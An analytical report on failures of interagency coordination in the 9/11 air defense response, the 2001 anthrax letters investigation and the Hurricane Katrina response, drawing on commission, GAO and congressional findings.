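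The northeast sector's officers did not pass the order to their pilots. Marr said he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his senior officers were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. At 10:10 the sector had told the Langley pilots that they had no clearance to shoot, and their only instruction was to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Nobody had told them about the hijackings either, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile.

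At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". But the pilots had not received the order and had not shot down any aircraft. The Defense Department did not circulate written rules of engagement until after 1 p.m.

Another group of fighters did receive permission to shoot, but from outside the military chain of command. Secret Service agents had an open line to FAA headquarters, whose staff told the control tower at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. The tower passed this on to the local Air National Guard wing, whose commander, General David Wherley, phoned the Secret Service. An agent relayed instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Wherley took them to mean "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to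 the pilot, and gave that order to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward.

By 10:45 two groups of American fighters were circling Washington under different rules of engagement. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about one of the groups, which came from Andrews. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon command center knew about that group that morning either.

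### The agencies' first accounts

For more than two years, official accounts made coordination between the FAA and NORAD look much better than it had been. In May 2003, NORAD officials testified that the FAA had notified them about United 93 at 9:16 and American 77 at 9:24. Those times would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to American 77. The officials also said they had launched the Langley fighters because of these hijackings.

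The 9/11 Commission's staff compared this testimony with tapes and logs from both agencies. Its June 2004 statement, *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, corrected the main errors. At 9:16 United 93 was still flying normally. The 9:24 entry in the northeast sector's log gave the tail number of American 11, not American 77. On the tapes, an officer launched the Langley fighters to chase American 11. Neither agency had mentioned that pursuit in any public timeline.

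The Commission did not investigate whether anyone had lied but referred the question to the two departments' inspectors general. The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined whether FAA officials had knowingly made false statements or failed to correct inaccurate ones.

The false timeline also pointed to the wrong remedy, because it implied that the FAA had warned the military in good time and that the fighters had been too slow. The tapes showed that the military had no warning of three of the four hijackings.

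### Whether a clearer lead would have saved lives

A single official with authority over both the FAA and the fighters could have prevented some of these delays. With so few minutes available, this would probably not have saved the people in the two towers.

If Boston had called the northeast sector about American 11 at 8:25, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the Otis fighters would have taken off at about 8:40. They would have had less than seven minutes to fly 153 miles, at nearly 1,400 miles an hour, and find an aircraft with its transponder off. A faster launch could have gained a few more minutes, but nobody yet knew that the hijackers intended to crash, so the fighters would have had orders only to follow the plane.

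The same fighters were in the air ten minutes before United 175 hit the South Tower. When they eventually headed for Manhattan, they covered about 115 miles in 12 minutes. If they had flown straight there from Otis at that speed, they would have arrived at about 9:09, six minutes after the crash.

American 77 is the best argument for a single leader. By 9:03 controllers in Indianapolis knew that an airliner had disappeared, and controllers in New York and Boston knew about the hijackings. An official with both pieces of information might have sent the Langley fighters toward Washington well before 9:23, and they could plausibly have arrived in time. The pilots would still have needed permission to shoot. At that point Bush was about to sit with schoolchildren in Florida, and Rumsfeld continued his intelligence briefing after hearing about the second crash in New York.

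With United 93, the military could have had enough notice but would probably still have lacked permission. The Commission estimated that the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. If the FAA had passed on Cleveland's question at 9:36, NORAD would have had at least 37 minutes, and the Langley fighters were over the city from about 10:00. But Cheney's authorization took at least 16 minutes to reach the northeast sector from the shelter. It arrived at 10:31, after United 93 would probably have hit its target. Earlier notice might have led Bush and Cheney to discuss a shootdown sooner, but it would not have made the order clearer to the officers who received it. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot the aircraft down. The Commission replied, "We are not so sure", and credited the passengers with saving many lives.

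An approval chain can therefore take longer than the event it is meant to control, even when everyone knows who leads. The FAA acted quickly when it needed no other agency's permission. At 9:25 the Command Center in Herndon stopped all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 landed safely. The hijacking protocol contained no precedent for either step.

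Faster permission to shoot would have increased the risk of shooting down an aircraft that had not been hijacked. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to attack. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. The northeast sector had also sent fighters to intercept Delta 1989, an airliner that Boston staff suspected only because, like the first two hijacked aircraft, it was a Boeing 767 flying west from Boston.

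### What changed afterwards

The FAA concentrated on improving its links with the military. AVweb's *FAA Responds to 9/11 Report* lists closer coordination with NORAD, shared radar information and instant communications with other agencies. These changes address the failures in the conference calls and in the search for American 77.

The president also shortened the approval chain. Later in September 2001, Pentagon officials disclosed that Bush had authorized two Air Force generals, one of them Arnold, to order a threatening airliner shot down as a last resort, if there was no time to reach the president, Rumsfeld or NORAD's commander. This removed the steps that had taken longest on September 11. It also meant a general might have to decide within minutes, using information from the FAA, whether an aircraft that had stopped responding was a weapon or an airliner with a faulty radio.

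## The FBI and the CDC in the 2001 anthrax letters

One week after the September 11 attacks, someone in Trenton, New Jersey, mailed letters containing anthrax spores to NBC News and the New York Post. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people normally catch from infected animals or their hides. Spores that enter a cut cause an easily treated skin infection, but spores that reach the lungs cause inhalation anthrax, which killed about three-quarters of the Americans known to have caught it in the 20th century. Two more letters, to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, followed on October 9.

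The letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them. According to GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), the first to die, on October 5, was an employee of American Media, a tabloid publisher in Florida. Two workers at the Brentwood mail center in Washington died on October 21 and 22, a New York hospital employee on October 31, and an elderly woman in Connecticut on November 21. Nine of the 22 worked for the Postal Service. David Heyman reported in *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* that more than 33,000 people needed preventive treatment.

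The attack was both a crime and an outbreak. The FBI led the criminal investigation, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within the Department of Health and Human Services, led the federal health response and supported state and local health departments. Both agencies needed the same powder, buildings and witnesses, but they had little experience working together.

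### Why the letters went to an Army laboratory

The FBI sent the letters to the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, probably because it already worked with the institute. Its own laboratory could not do all the necessary tests, and the Army institute had been analyzing samples for it since 1998, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The CDC had a laboratory of similar standing in Atlanta. The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, a critical account of the response, reported that the FBI could have brought in the CDC's experts but did not.

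This arrangement gave the FBI control over the results. An official at the Army institute told GAO that its staff could not discuss their tests without the FBI's approval. The FBI had a good reason for secrecy, since the culprit might work at one of the few laboratories that handled the bacterium. Investigators eventually identified 16 American laboratories that had held the same strain before the attacks. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army institute, had mailed the letters. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial.

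The CDC never examined any of the letters. Mitchell Cohen, its liaison to the FBI on anthrax, told The Nation that he had seen only photographs of the NBC letter. The CDC's director, Jeffrey Koplan, wrote to Senator Grassley that no CDC staff had gone to the Army laboratory to watch the tests. Sharing the evidence should have been easier than in the Flight 800 investigation, because scientists can divide a powder. Major General John Parker (2001) testified in *Terrorism Through the Mail* that on October 17 the Army institute gave the FBI some of the Daschle powder to send to another laboratory. The FBI could probably have sent some to the CDC too.

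The CDC heard about the results secondhand, mostly on conference calls. The dates below come from Parker, whose command included the institute, and from GAO.

| What the Army laboratory found in the Daschle letter | When the FBI heard | When the CDC heard |
|---|---|---|
| The powder was anthrax, and one scientist called it "weaponized" | October 15 | October 15 |
| The powder contained only spores, which suggested that someone had refined it | By October 18 | Probably by October 18 |
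| Some particles were single spores, and larger clumps crumbled easily | Evening of October 19 | October 22 according to the FBI, October 24 according to the CDC's liaison |

On October 16 the institute replaced "weaponized" with "professionally done" and "energetic", because its staff were not really familiar with weaponized material. Health officials could not tell from any of these words whether mail sorters were in danger.

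### Duplicate samples in New Jersey

J.T. Caruso, a senior FBI official, told senators in October 2001 that the FBI was coordinating its sampling and testing with the CDC, according to Boston University's *Senators Try To Get A Handle On Anthrax Outbreak* (2001). The coordination sometimes failed in New Jersey. After anthrax turned up in a mail bin at the Princeton post office, the FBI and the health agencies could not agree on who should swab the building, so both did. The state's public health laboratory then had to process two batches of samples, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Teamwork Is a Struggle* reported in November 2001.

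George DiFerdinando, the state's acting health commissioner, said his department used its own samples to make health decisions and the FBI could keep the FBI's samples for court. At another post office, in Ewing, the department took new swabs because the military laboratory had not processed the FBI's samples after two weeks. The new swabs came back negative.

Laboratories had little capacity to spare for this. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) reported that a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples between October and December, with some working around the clock. An agreed sampling method and a common record of who had handled each swab, much like the evidence log that accident investigators wanted after Flight 800, could probably have met the needs of both investigations.

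### From the Daschle letter to the deaths at Brentwood

The letter to Senator Daschle passed through Brentwood, where about 2,500 people worked, on Friday, October 12. The sorting machines squeezed about 37,000 letters an hour between belts and rollers, and postal staff typically blew the dust out of such machines with compressed air. The following account relies mainly on GAO's chronology.

On Monday, October 15, an aide opened the letter in the Hart Senate Office Building. Staff in Daschle's office, people in neighboring offices and emergency workers received nasal swabs and three days of antibiotics. The Army institute saw that the powder dispersed easily into the air, and the CDC's liaison joined a conference call about the institute's first results. New Jersey's state epidemiologist told postal workers in Trenton that their chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

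In the early hours of Tuesday, October 16, the liaison passed the description of the powder to his CDC colleagues. Later that day, according to The Nation, Army scientists described the powder as "going poof". Cohen recalled that they expressed no concern about the spread of inhalation anthrax, because the FBI had told them the letter was well sealed. The powder's potency was public by that afternoon, when PBS NewsHour's *Wing of Senate Building Closed Amid Anthrax Concerns* (2001) reported that Army tests had found a particularly potent form of anthrax.

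On Wednesday, October 17, the Postal Service learned that the Senate mailroom had tested positive. It arranged tests at Brentwood, although the CDC considered them unnecessary. The New York Times described the powder in the Daschle letter as "high-grade", according to California Healthline's *Potent Grade of Anthrax Found in Daschle Letter, 29 Exposed*.

On Thursday, October 18, the CDC confirmed that a New Jersey letter carrier had skin anthrax. The Postal Service closed the Trenton mail center within hours on the advice of state health officials. The CDC had not initially recommended closing the whole building, because it regarded skin anthrax as readily treatable. A local hazardous materials team ran two quick tests at Brentwood, and both were negative. The postmaster general held a press conference there with a deputy director of the FBI and assured employees that they were not at risk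 of inhalation anthrax. A contractor began taking more reliable samples that evening, but the positive results did not arrive until October 22. Thomas Morris Jr., a Brentwood worker, also sought medical attention on October 18.

On Friday, October 19, a hospital told the CDC that it had admitted another Brentwood worker with possible inhalation anthrax. The CDC asked the FBI how large the spores were and how easily they could become airborne. That evening the Army institute told the FBI about the particles' size, but nobody from the CDC or the Postal Service was present.

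On Saturday, October 20, CDC staff arrived at Brentwood. Postal officials said the CDC told them there was no reason to close the building unless an employee had a confirmed case of inhalation anthrax. A CDC doctor toured the building without protective clothing, which reassured the plant manager that it was safe.

On Sunday, October 21, the CDC confirmed that the worker admitted on Friday had inhalation anthrax. The Postal Service closed the mail-processing floor, and health officials began giving out antibiotics. Morris died that day. Another worker, Joseph Curseen Jr., went to a hospital, where doctors judged his chest X-ray normal and sent him home. He returned on Monday and died. Two other Brentwood workers caught inhalation anthrax and survived.

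### Withheld results and the mistake about sealed envelopes

The CDC's main mistake was to believe that a taped, unopened envelope could not release enough spores to cause inhalation anthrax. The CDC believed this for three reasons. No postal workers had become ill after the earlier letters to Florida and New York. The recovered envelopes had arrived sealed, so the people who opened them seemed to be the ones in danger. The available science suggested that spores tend to clump and that a person would have to inhale thousands of them to become ill.

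The first reason came from experience with natural outbreaks. Once epidemiologists understand how a natural disease spreads, the risk usually stays much the same from one group of patients to the next. But an attacker can change the powder between mailings, so the first cases may be a poor guide to later ones. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Hears of Public Health Response to Anthrax Contamination Through the Mail* (2001) reported that the CDC assumed for nearly a week that the Daschle anthrax resembled the earlier batches.

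The FBI's secrecy explains only part of the delay at Brentwood. The most important result it withheld was the particle size, which it did not have until the evening of October 19. If the FBI had told the CDC immediately, the Postal Service might have closed Brentwood about a day and a half sooner. Morris was already seeking treatment by then, so this would probably have come late for him. Curseen would have had a better chance, because he might have started antibiotics on Saturday, or his doctors might have been more suspicious of his symptoms on Sunday.

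The CDC already had other warnings. By October 16 it had heard the words "weaponized" and "energetic." The contaminated Senate mailroom suggested that spores could escape from a sealed letter, and the infected letter carrier in New Jersey showed that postal workers were at risk. On Friday the CDC knew that a Brentwood worker might have inhalation anthrax, but it waited for laboratory confirmation before recommending closure. The Postal Service had asked for nasal swabs and medication for Brentwood employees before the closure, but public health officials said neither was necessary.

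Health officials in Florida acted sooner with the same scientific knowledge. On October 12 the Palm Beach County health department offered antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled American Media's mail, three days before tests confirmed contamination at their post office. The department's director told GAO that the only risk of acting immediately was criticism for wasting public money. New Jersey's state epidemiologist did not learn about Florida's response until a year later. He said that if he had known, his state would very likely have begun testing the Trenton center at once. GAO described this as an information-sharing problem among public health agencies.

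The critics make a better case about access to the powder. Julie Gerberding, then a senior CDC official, told Senator Grassley's staff that someone should have seen the anthrax before the CDC made predictions about it. The Nation argued that CDC scientists could have anticipated the danger if they had seen the powder, perhaps by running the envelope through a mail sorter with clean ones. That is plausible, but the CDC did not think Brentwood needed testing, so it might not have thought of this experiment either. The argument is weaker for the NBC letter, because too little powder remained for anyone to measure the particles. Parker testified that the Army laboratory reported on an interagency call on October 17 that several antibiotics worked, and the CDC began recommending a cheaper antibiotic the next day. The magazine's claim that the laboratory never told the CDC about these results is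 therefore doubtful.

The CDC later accepted much of the blame. It told GAO that it would likely have made different decisions in some places if it had known more about the powder and better understood the information it received. In July 2002, one of its senior scientists told a House subcommittee that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know".

### Silence in Florida and reassurance in Washington

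In Florida, public health officials stopped holding press briefings when the FBI took over the investigation of the first death. Senator Max Cleland of Georgia said the FBI had urged them to keep quiet to protect its case. Jean Malecki, director of the Palm Beach County health department, told the Los Angeles Times that afterward "there really was no public health message out there". She did not blame anyone but said the health message had to come first.

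The priorities in the 2001 interagency plan supported Malecki unless secrecy could help prevent another attack, and the sender mailed more letters four days after the Florida death. That risk would justify withholding details of the evidence, but not stopping general advice about symptoms and precautions. FBI officials told the newspaper that they shared anything relevant to public health and withheld the rest.

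In a national poll in October 2001, respondents rated the CDC's director and the surgeon general as more reliable sources of information about a bioterrorism outbreak than the other federal officials in the survey. GAO, which reported the poll, also noted complaints that CDC officials were not the most visible spokespeople at first. But more prominent CDC spokespeople might not have protected anyone at Brentwood, because until October 21 the CDC advised that postal workers faced little risk.

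Some of the confusion came from the CDC's own advice, not from the FBI. The CDC switched its recommended antibiotic from ciprofloxacin to doxycycline for sound medical reasons, but postal workers thought they were getting an inferior drug. In December, it suggested that people who had finished 60 days of antibiotics might consider 40 more, without making clear that its own experts disagreed about the right length. Splitting decisions between agencies also caused resentment. Congress's own physician handled the response on Capitol Hill, while the Postal Service relied on the CDC's advice. The Hart building closed within about a day and a half, while Brentwood stayed open for six days, which some postal workers took as evidence that officials cared less about them.

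In the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Terrorism Through the Mail* (2002), Senator Joseph Lieberman complained of "multi-voiced disharmony" from government officials. By the end of October 2001, the White House had made Tom Ridge, head of its new Office of Homeland Security, the government's main spokesperson on anthrax.

### Three legal claims to the lead

Cleland blamed conflicting laws and orders for the trouble. In November 2001 he told the Los Angeles Times that three bodies had a claim to lead:

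- The CDC had one under a law that Congress passed in 2000, which he said made it the lead agency in a bioterrorism attack.
- The Justice Department had one under a presidential order.
- Ridge had one under another order, which put him in charge as director of homeland security.

Cleland was simplifying when he attributed the Justice Department's role to an order from President Bush. That role dated from President Clinton's Directive 39, which separated crisis management from consequence management. Ridge's claim was also weaker in practice than it sounded. Bush had created Ridge's office on October 8 to develop and coordinate a national strategy, and GAO found that it played a limited part because it was just starting work.

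In practice, the CDC coordinated the health response, the FBI ran the criminal investigation, and the EPA oversaw the cleanup. The CDC later told GAO that the lines of authority had been "very confusing" and that nobody had clear responsibility for coordinating the whole response. Postal managers said people in early discussions did not always have the authority to make decisions, so decisions had to wait while more senior officials learned about the issues. In October, Ridge called health and law enforcement officials to the White House and told them to improve their relations.

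Nobody had also settled whether the Postal Service, Ridge's office or the state would pay to treat postal workers. After the Trenton closure, New Jersey health officials advised the workers late on a Friday afternoon to ask their own doctors about antibiotics. The local mayor disagreed and arranged for a hospital to treat them immediately. The Postal Service paid the hospital $618,000 in June 2002, about three months after receiving the bill.

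Cleland proposed a law to put the CDC in charge of any future bioterrorism response, which would have strengthened the agency's claim to see the evidence. But the CDC admitted that it had not been fully prepared to coordinate even the federal health agencies, and it had advised keeping Brentwood open. Clearer leadership would have helped most if it had also forced the CDC to test its assumptions against what the Army laboratory, the Postal Service and Florida's doctors knew.

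### How well the agencies communicated

GAO's 2003 finding that communication among response agencies was generally effective does not necessarily contradict the critics. It came from local and state officials describing their contacts with one another and with nearby police, emergency managers and hazardous materials teams. GAO also excluded the criminal investigation from the report.

Even so, some of those officials told GAO that the criminal investigation had hindered them. In one area, health officials could not get some information from the FBI because they lacked security clearances, and they said getting details about the spores sooner might have changed their response. A laboratory director said the investigation limited what he could tell doctors about test results. So the finding that communication was generally effective is weak evidence against the complaints about the FBI.

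GAO's 2004 report on the Postal Service is better evidence because it examined how the FBI shared information with the CDC. The FBI had given liaisons from the CDC and the Postal Inspection Service space at its headquarters, and the liaisons told GAO they generally received timely information. This undermines The Nation's claim that the FBI excluded the CDC. The particle-size result was an important exception. GAO could not establish whether the CDC's liaison received it on October 22 or October 24, and found that participants often had not kept records of what they shared.

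The liaisons also did little for local health departments. Washington's health director said he first read that the anthrax was "weaponized" in a newspaper. If he saw the early coverage, this was no more than five days after the CDC heard the word from the Army laboratory. His department also learned from the news media that several federal mailrooms contained spores.

### Liaisons, joint training and later cases

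The CDC made its liaison post at the FBI permanent, and the two agencies held joint training based on what they had learned. In 2003 the FBI produced the *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* in consultation with public health officials and an Army command. It explains how health interviews can help find the source of an outbreak. If a patient's coworkers are all healthy, for example, investigators may be able to rule out the workplace. Both detectives and doctors can use that information, which is a good reason to plan the interviews together.

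Each agency also tried to fix its own weaknesses. The FBI created a unit in 2003 for investigations involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science. The CDC opened an emergency operations center with staff from FEMA and the Defense Department. The Postal Service appointed a vice president for emergency preparedness so that one person would be responsible for decisions.

Some evidence suggests that the response to suspicious mail improved after 2001. When ricin, a poison made from castor beans, was found at a South Carolina postal facility in October 2003, the new Department of Homeland Security immediately took the lead and consulted the other agencies. Postal managers told GAO that everyone quickly agreed on what to do. The following month, the Postal Service closed 11 facilities around Washington because of a preliminary positive test for anthrax at a Navy mailroom, then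 reopened them within two days after further tests came back negative. In 2001, it had kept Brentwood open until the CDC confirmed that a worker was ill.

Agencies still withheld urgent information from one another. In November 2003, workers at a mail-sorting site outside the White House intercepted a letter containing ricin. The Secret Service identified the poison but waited two days to tell the FBI and the Postal Service, which would have liked to start monitoring its employees' health. GAO reported no illnesses in these cases, so they are weak evidence of whether the FBI and the CDC could now investigate an outbreak together.

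## DHS, FEMA and the military after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on August 29, 2005. Its storm surge broke through New Orleans's levees and floodwalls and flooded about 80 percent of the city. In its report *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs put the death toll at more than 1,500 and found that tens of thousands of people went without basic essentials for almost a week.

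The cause of the disaster was clear, and forecasters had warned of the hurricane for days. The government also had new rules, written after September 11, that were supposed to settle who would lead, and Katrina was the first major test of them.

### Directive 5 and the National Response Plan

In February 2003 President George W. Bush issued *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, which made the secretary of homeland security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management". It also treated crisis management and consequence management, which had been separate, as a single function.

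The secretary was to coordinate federal resources if any one of four conditions applied:

- Another federal agency asked the secretary for help.
- State and local authorities were overwhelmed and had requested federal assistance.
- More than one federal agency had become substantially involved.
- The president told the secretary to take charge.

Almost any large disaster would meet the third condition. But Directive 5 left every agency's legal powers unchanged and only required the agencies to cooperate. It kept troops under the defense secretary and left criminal investigations of terrorism to the attorney general. The secretary of homeland security was responsible for coordinating the whole response but had to ask the Defense Department for helicopters.

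Directive 5 also required the secretary to write a single plan for all kinds of emergencies. The government adopted this National Response Plan in December 2004, and the heads of 30 federal agencies signed it. The plan divided the work into 15 emergency support functions, such as transportation and medical services, each with at least one primary agency.

Some of these assignments were likely to cause disputes. The plan made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department jointly responsible for public safety without specifying how to divide the work. It made the Department of Health and Human Services responsible for medical services, although the government's disaster medical teams belonged to FEMA, which had become part of DHS in 2003.

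Few officials knew the plan well. The Senate committee found in its chapter *Failures in National Response Plan* that DHS had relied largely on online training, with some sessions lasting only 15 to 20 minutes. DHS held one large exercise, in April 2005, and its inspector general concluded that participants at every level of government fundamentally misunderstood the plan and many were confused about the two senior federal posts in the field.

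### The two field posts

| | Principal Federal Official | Federal Coordinating Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the appointment | The secretary of homeland security | The president |
| Legal basis | The National Response Plan | The Stafford Act |
| Main job | Represent the secretary and coordinate the overall federal response | Assess what relief people needed, open field offices and coordinate federal aid |
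| Power to give orders | None over the coordinating officer or other federal and state officials | Could act to get Stafford Act aid delivered, mostly through work that FEMA assigned to other agencies |

Before 2005, the coordinating officer led the federal response on the ground. The plan put a principal federal official alongside this officer as "the lead federal official", but Congress had not created the new post or given it any powers, so its holder had a weaker legal position than the coordinating officer. The two were expected to work closely together, but the plan did not specify what should happen if they disagreed.

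Bruce Baughman, Alabama's emergency management director, told the Senate committee that in Louisiana "we had two people in charge" and that their roles weren't clear. Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, who later held both posts, thought the problem would recur whenever the president used the Stafford Act.

According to the White House review *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), Allen also complained that when agencies disliked his instructions as principal federal official, they asked their headquarters in Washington to reverse them.

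### From the first declaration to Allen's appointment

On Saturday, August 27, two days before landfall, Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana at the request of Governor Kathleen Blanco. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, was at home working on other matters. The Senate committee reported in the chapter *Federal Preparations* that his only apparent work on Katrina that day was receiving a briefing about a FEMA video conference.

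Chertoff joined the next conference on Sunday. He asked Michael Brown, FEMA's director, whether anyone had contacted the military, and Brown replied that military staff at Louisiana's emergency center were "fully engaged". State officials said they were satisfied with the federal help. Chertoff accepted these assurances and did not ask how many supplies FEMA had in place or whether they would be enough.

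He also did not appoint a principal federal official that weekend, although DHS had appointed one months in advance for events like the Super Bowl. He later testified that the post carried no command authority and that Brown, one of the department's most senior officials, already had all the authority he needed.

Katrina reached Louisiana at 6:10 on Monday morning. About two hours later, the National Weather Service received a report that a levee had broken. At 5 p.m. local time, the DHS operations center was still telling senior officials that preliminary reports indicated the levees had not been breached. At about the same time, Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA public affairs official, saw the flooding from a Coast Guard helicopter. He phoned Brown at about 7 p.m., and Brown testified that he then called the White House. The operations center's summary of Bahamonde's account reached the White House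 just after midnight in Washington, and the center described the breaches in a report the next morning.

Brown preferred to deal with the White House directly. He testified that he had spoken to officials there at least 30 times over the weekend, and he considered the post of principal federal official "silly" because it added a layer of bureaucracy. The Senate committee concluded that he had refused to communicate with Chertoff and called this insubordinate. As a result, the White House could hear from Brown, who was running the response, but Chertoff, the cabinet secretary responsible for it, could not. Chertoff shared some of the blame. He called Brown his "battlefield commander", but by Brown's account the two did not speak over the weekend except on Sunday's conference.

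On Tuesday, August 30, about 36 hours after landfall, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff issued a memorandum in which he named FEMA Director Michael Brown principal federal official and declared Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", the National Response Plan's term for an event that needed a coordinated federal response.

The Senate committee considered this declaration redundant, because Bush's emergency declaration on Saturday had already made Katrina such an incident, and Chertoff agreed. The White House review blamed the plan's wording. One passage made the secretary responsible for declaring these incidents, while another automatically counted every Stafford Act declaration as one. The plan was also unclear about what officials should do differently once an incident was declared, and they were already using many of its procedures, so the late declaration probably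 did little harm by itself. The late appointment mattered more, because an official in place on Saturday could have brought federal, state and local officials together before the storm cut their communications.

Brown was a poor choice for principal federal official. He had little experience in emergency management and had not taken the required training. He also remained FEMA's director, although the plan barred anyone in the role from holding another post that could distract from the incident. A minor earthquake struck California on September 1, and a serious one would have needed the FEMA director's attention too.

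But holding both jobs let Brown give the coordinating officers orders that a principal federal official could not, because he supervised them as FEMA's director. The conflict between the two posts was therefore less of an obstacle in the first week than the formal rules suggest. Brown's more immediate problem was that he had no organization ready. On Wednesday evening, almost 60 hours after landfall, he was still working on a chart of his staff. The main federal field office was in Baton Rouge, nearly 80 miles from New Orleans, and key parts of it took another two weeks to assemble.

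Chertoff appointed Allen as Brown's deputy on September 5. Two days later Allen opened a forward headquarters in New Orleans aboard the USS Iwo Jima, and on September 9 he replaced Brown as principal federal official. Because Allen did not run FEMA, he had no authority over the coordinating officers. On September 21 the government solved this by also making him the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama.

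The White House review called Allen's appointments critical to the response. He seems to have improved coordination, but conditions were already getting easier when he arrived. Rescuers had reached most of the people on rooftops, and thousands of troops were there. The senior federal and state coordinators in Louisiana did not agree on joint priorities until September 11 and produced their first joint action plan on September 14.

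### The unused catastrophe annex

Federal disaster aid normally works as a "pull" system, in which states identify what they need and request it. The National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex covered disasters that left state and local governments unable to do this. If the secretary of homeland security activated the annex, federal agencies would start sending people and supplies toward the disaster without waiting for requests.

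On August 27, Janet Benini, who had worked on the catastrophe plan at the White House, emailed a FEMA official to ask whether there was any talk of activating it, since a Category 4 hurricane was heading for New Orleans. The official replied that he had heard of none, and Chertoff never activated the plan.

Chertoff later said he understood the annex to be for events that came with too little warning to prepare with the states. The annex contained no such limit. A draft supplement did refer to "no-notice" and "short-notice" events, but its supply schedule also mentioned hurricanes. David Walker, the head of GAO, told the Senate committee that being less proactive about a known disaster "just defies common sense". Chertoff's reading had some basis in the draft, but Walker's objection is more convincing. Warning helps only if the state can use it to prepare, and officials had good reason to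 expect that a storm of this size would overwhelm Louisiana.

It is less clear how much the annex would have achieved. It gave the federal government no new legal powers, and supplies would generally have stayed at staging areas until state or local officials asked for them. The supplement, which listed what each agency should send and when, was 99 percent complete by late 2004, but the Defense Department then held it up over an agreement on paying for some medical care in emergencies. The agencies didn't settle that agreement until around September 6, eight days after landfall, so they had no approved list to follow before then. Activation might still have made agencies act more urgently, and the Senate committee thought it could have moved some supplies and military help earlier.

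### Separate commands for active-duty troops and the National Guard

Two military forces responded to Katrina under different commanders. Active-duty troops answered to the president through the defense secretary and U.S. Northern Command, the military headquarters that defends the US homeland. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré commanded them in the field as head of Joint Task Force Katrina. The National Guard answered to the governors. Its part-time soldiers serve their states unless the president calls them into federal service.

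The Guard arrived in large numbers first. The White House review gives these figures:

| Date | Active-duty troops | National Guard |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | About 3,000 | |
| September 2 | | Nearly 22,000 in the region, including 6,500 in New Orleans |
| September 5 | 14,232 | |
| Eventual total | | More than 50,000 |

The Senate committee put the eventual number of active-duty troops at more than 20,000.

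Active-duty and National Guard forces mostly worked separately, in different areas. For the first two days, Northern Command did not know which Guard forces were on the ground, and Honoré's headquarters lacked information about more than half the troops in the disaster area. His engineering staff could not coordinate with Guard units around New Orleans, so some units waited for suitable work. FEMA also asked the Pentagon for help without knowing whether Guard units were already providing it.

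Requests for troops were just as scattered. Major General Bennett Landreneau, who led Louisiana's Guard, asked directly for troops from other states, the National Guard Bureau in Washington and Honoré. William Lokey, FEMA's coordinating officer in Louisiana, did not think this was improper, but he said such requests led to duplication and gaps. Requests that went through FEMA could be slow, because getting active-duty forces to a disaster involved 21 steps.

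Late on Friday, September 2, the White House proposed that a single officer command both the Guard and the active-duty troops in Louisiana, answering to Blanco for the former and to Bush for the latter. Such an officer later became known as a dual-status commander. Blanco refused the next day. She wanted more federal help but did not want to give up control of her Guard. Bush sent more active-duty troops anyway, and they served under Honoré.

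Blanco had a practical reason to protect the Guard's status, because Guard soldiers under a governor can generally do police work, while federal law restricts active-duty troops from doing so. The proposal might have preserved this difference, but it would still have put a state force under an officer who also answered to the president, during a public argument over who was to blame.

Her refusal could not have caused the failures of the first five days, because the proposal came at the end of that period. By Friday morning about 15,000 people had already left the Superdome, the stadium where many residents had taken shelter. A single commander could have prevented much of the duplication if appointed before landfall, but by September 3 the appointment could mainly have made the rest of the operation more efficient.

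### How the three reports assigned blame

The House Select Bipartisan Committee published *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) on February 15, and the White House review followed eight days later. According to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), the House report listed hundreds of mistakes and misjudgments and assigned blame, while the White House review acknowledged inexperienced managers and weak leadership but did not assess who was at fault. The White House review also included a section on what had gone right.

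The White House reviewers had a narrower task, since Bush had asked them to examine only the federal response. They concluded that structural flaws made the system unsuitable for a catastrophe. This conclusion is reasonable, but it was also convenient for an administration investigating itself.

In its May report, the Senate committee criticized the plan. It also faulted Chertoff for failing to prepare his department and Brown for ignoring the plan. According to an Associated Press account quoted in the Jackson Free Press' *Don't we know it. AP is reporting*, the committee also singled out Bush and the White House for appearing indifferent until two days after the storm hit, and New Orleans for neglecting for years to prepare.

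The investigators also disagreed about whether one person should hold two posts. The Senate committee criticized Brown for serving as both FEMA director and principal federal official, and noted that Allen's two field posts also seemed inconsistent with the plan. The White House review found that Brown's FEMA job had helped him get around the limits of the field post, and it praised Allen's double appointment. Both had a point, because the plan's rule against combining posts protected the official's time, but following it strictly would have left that official without authority over the coordinating officers.

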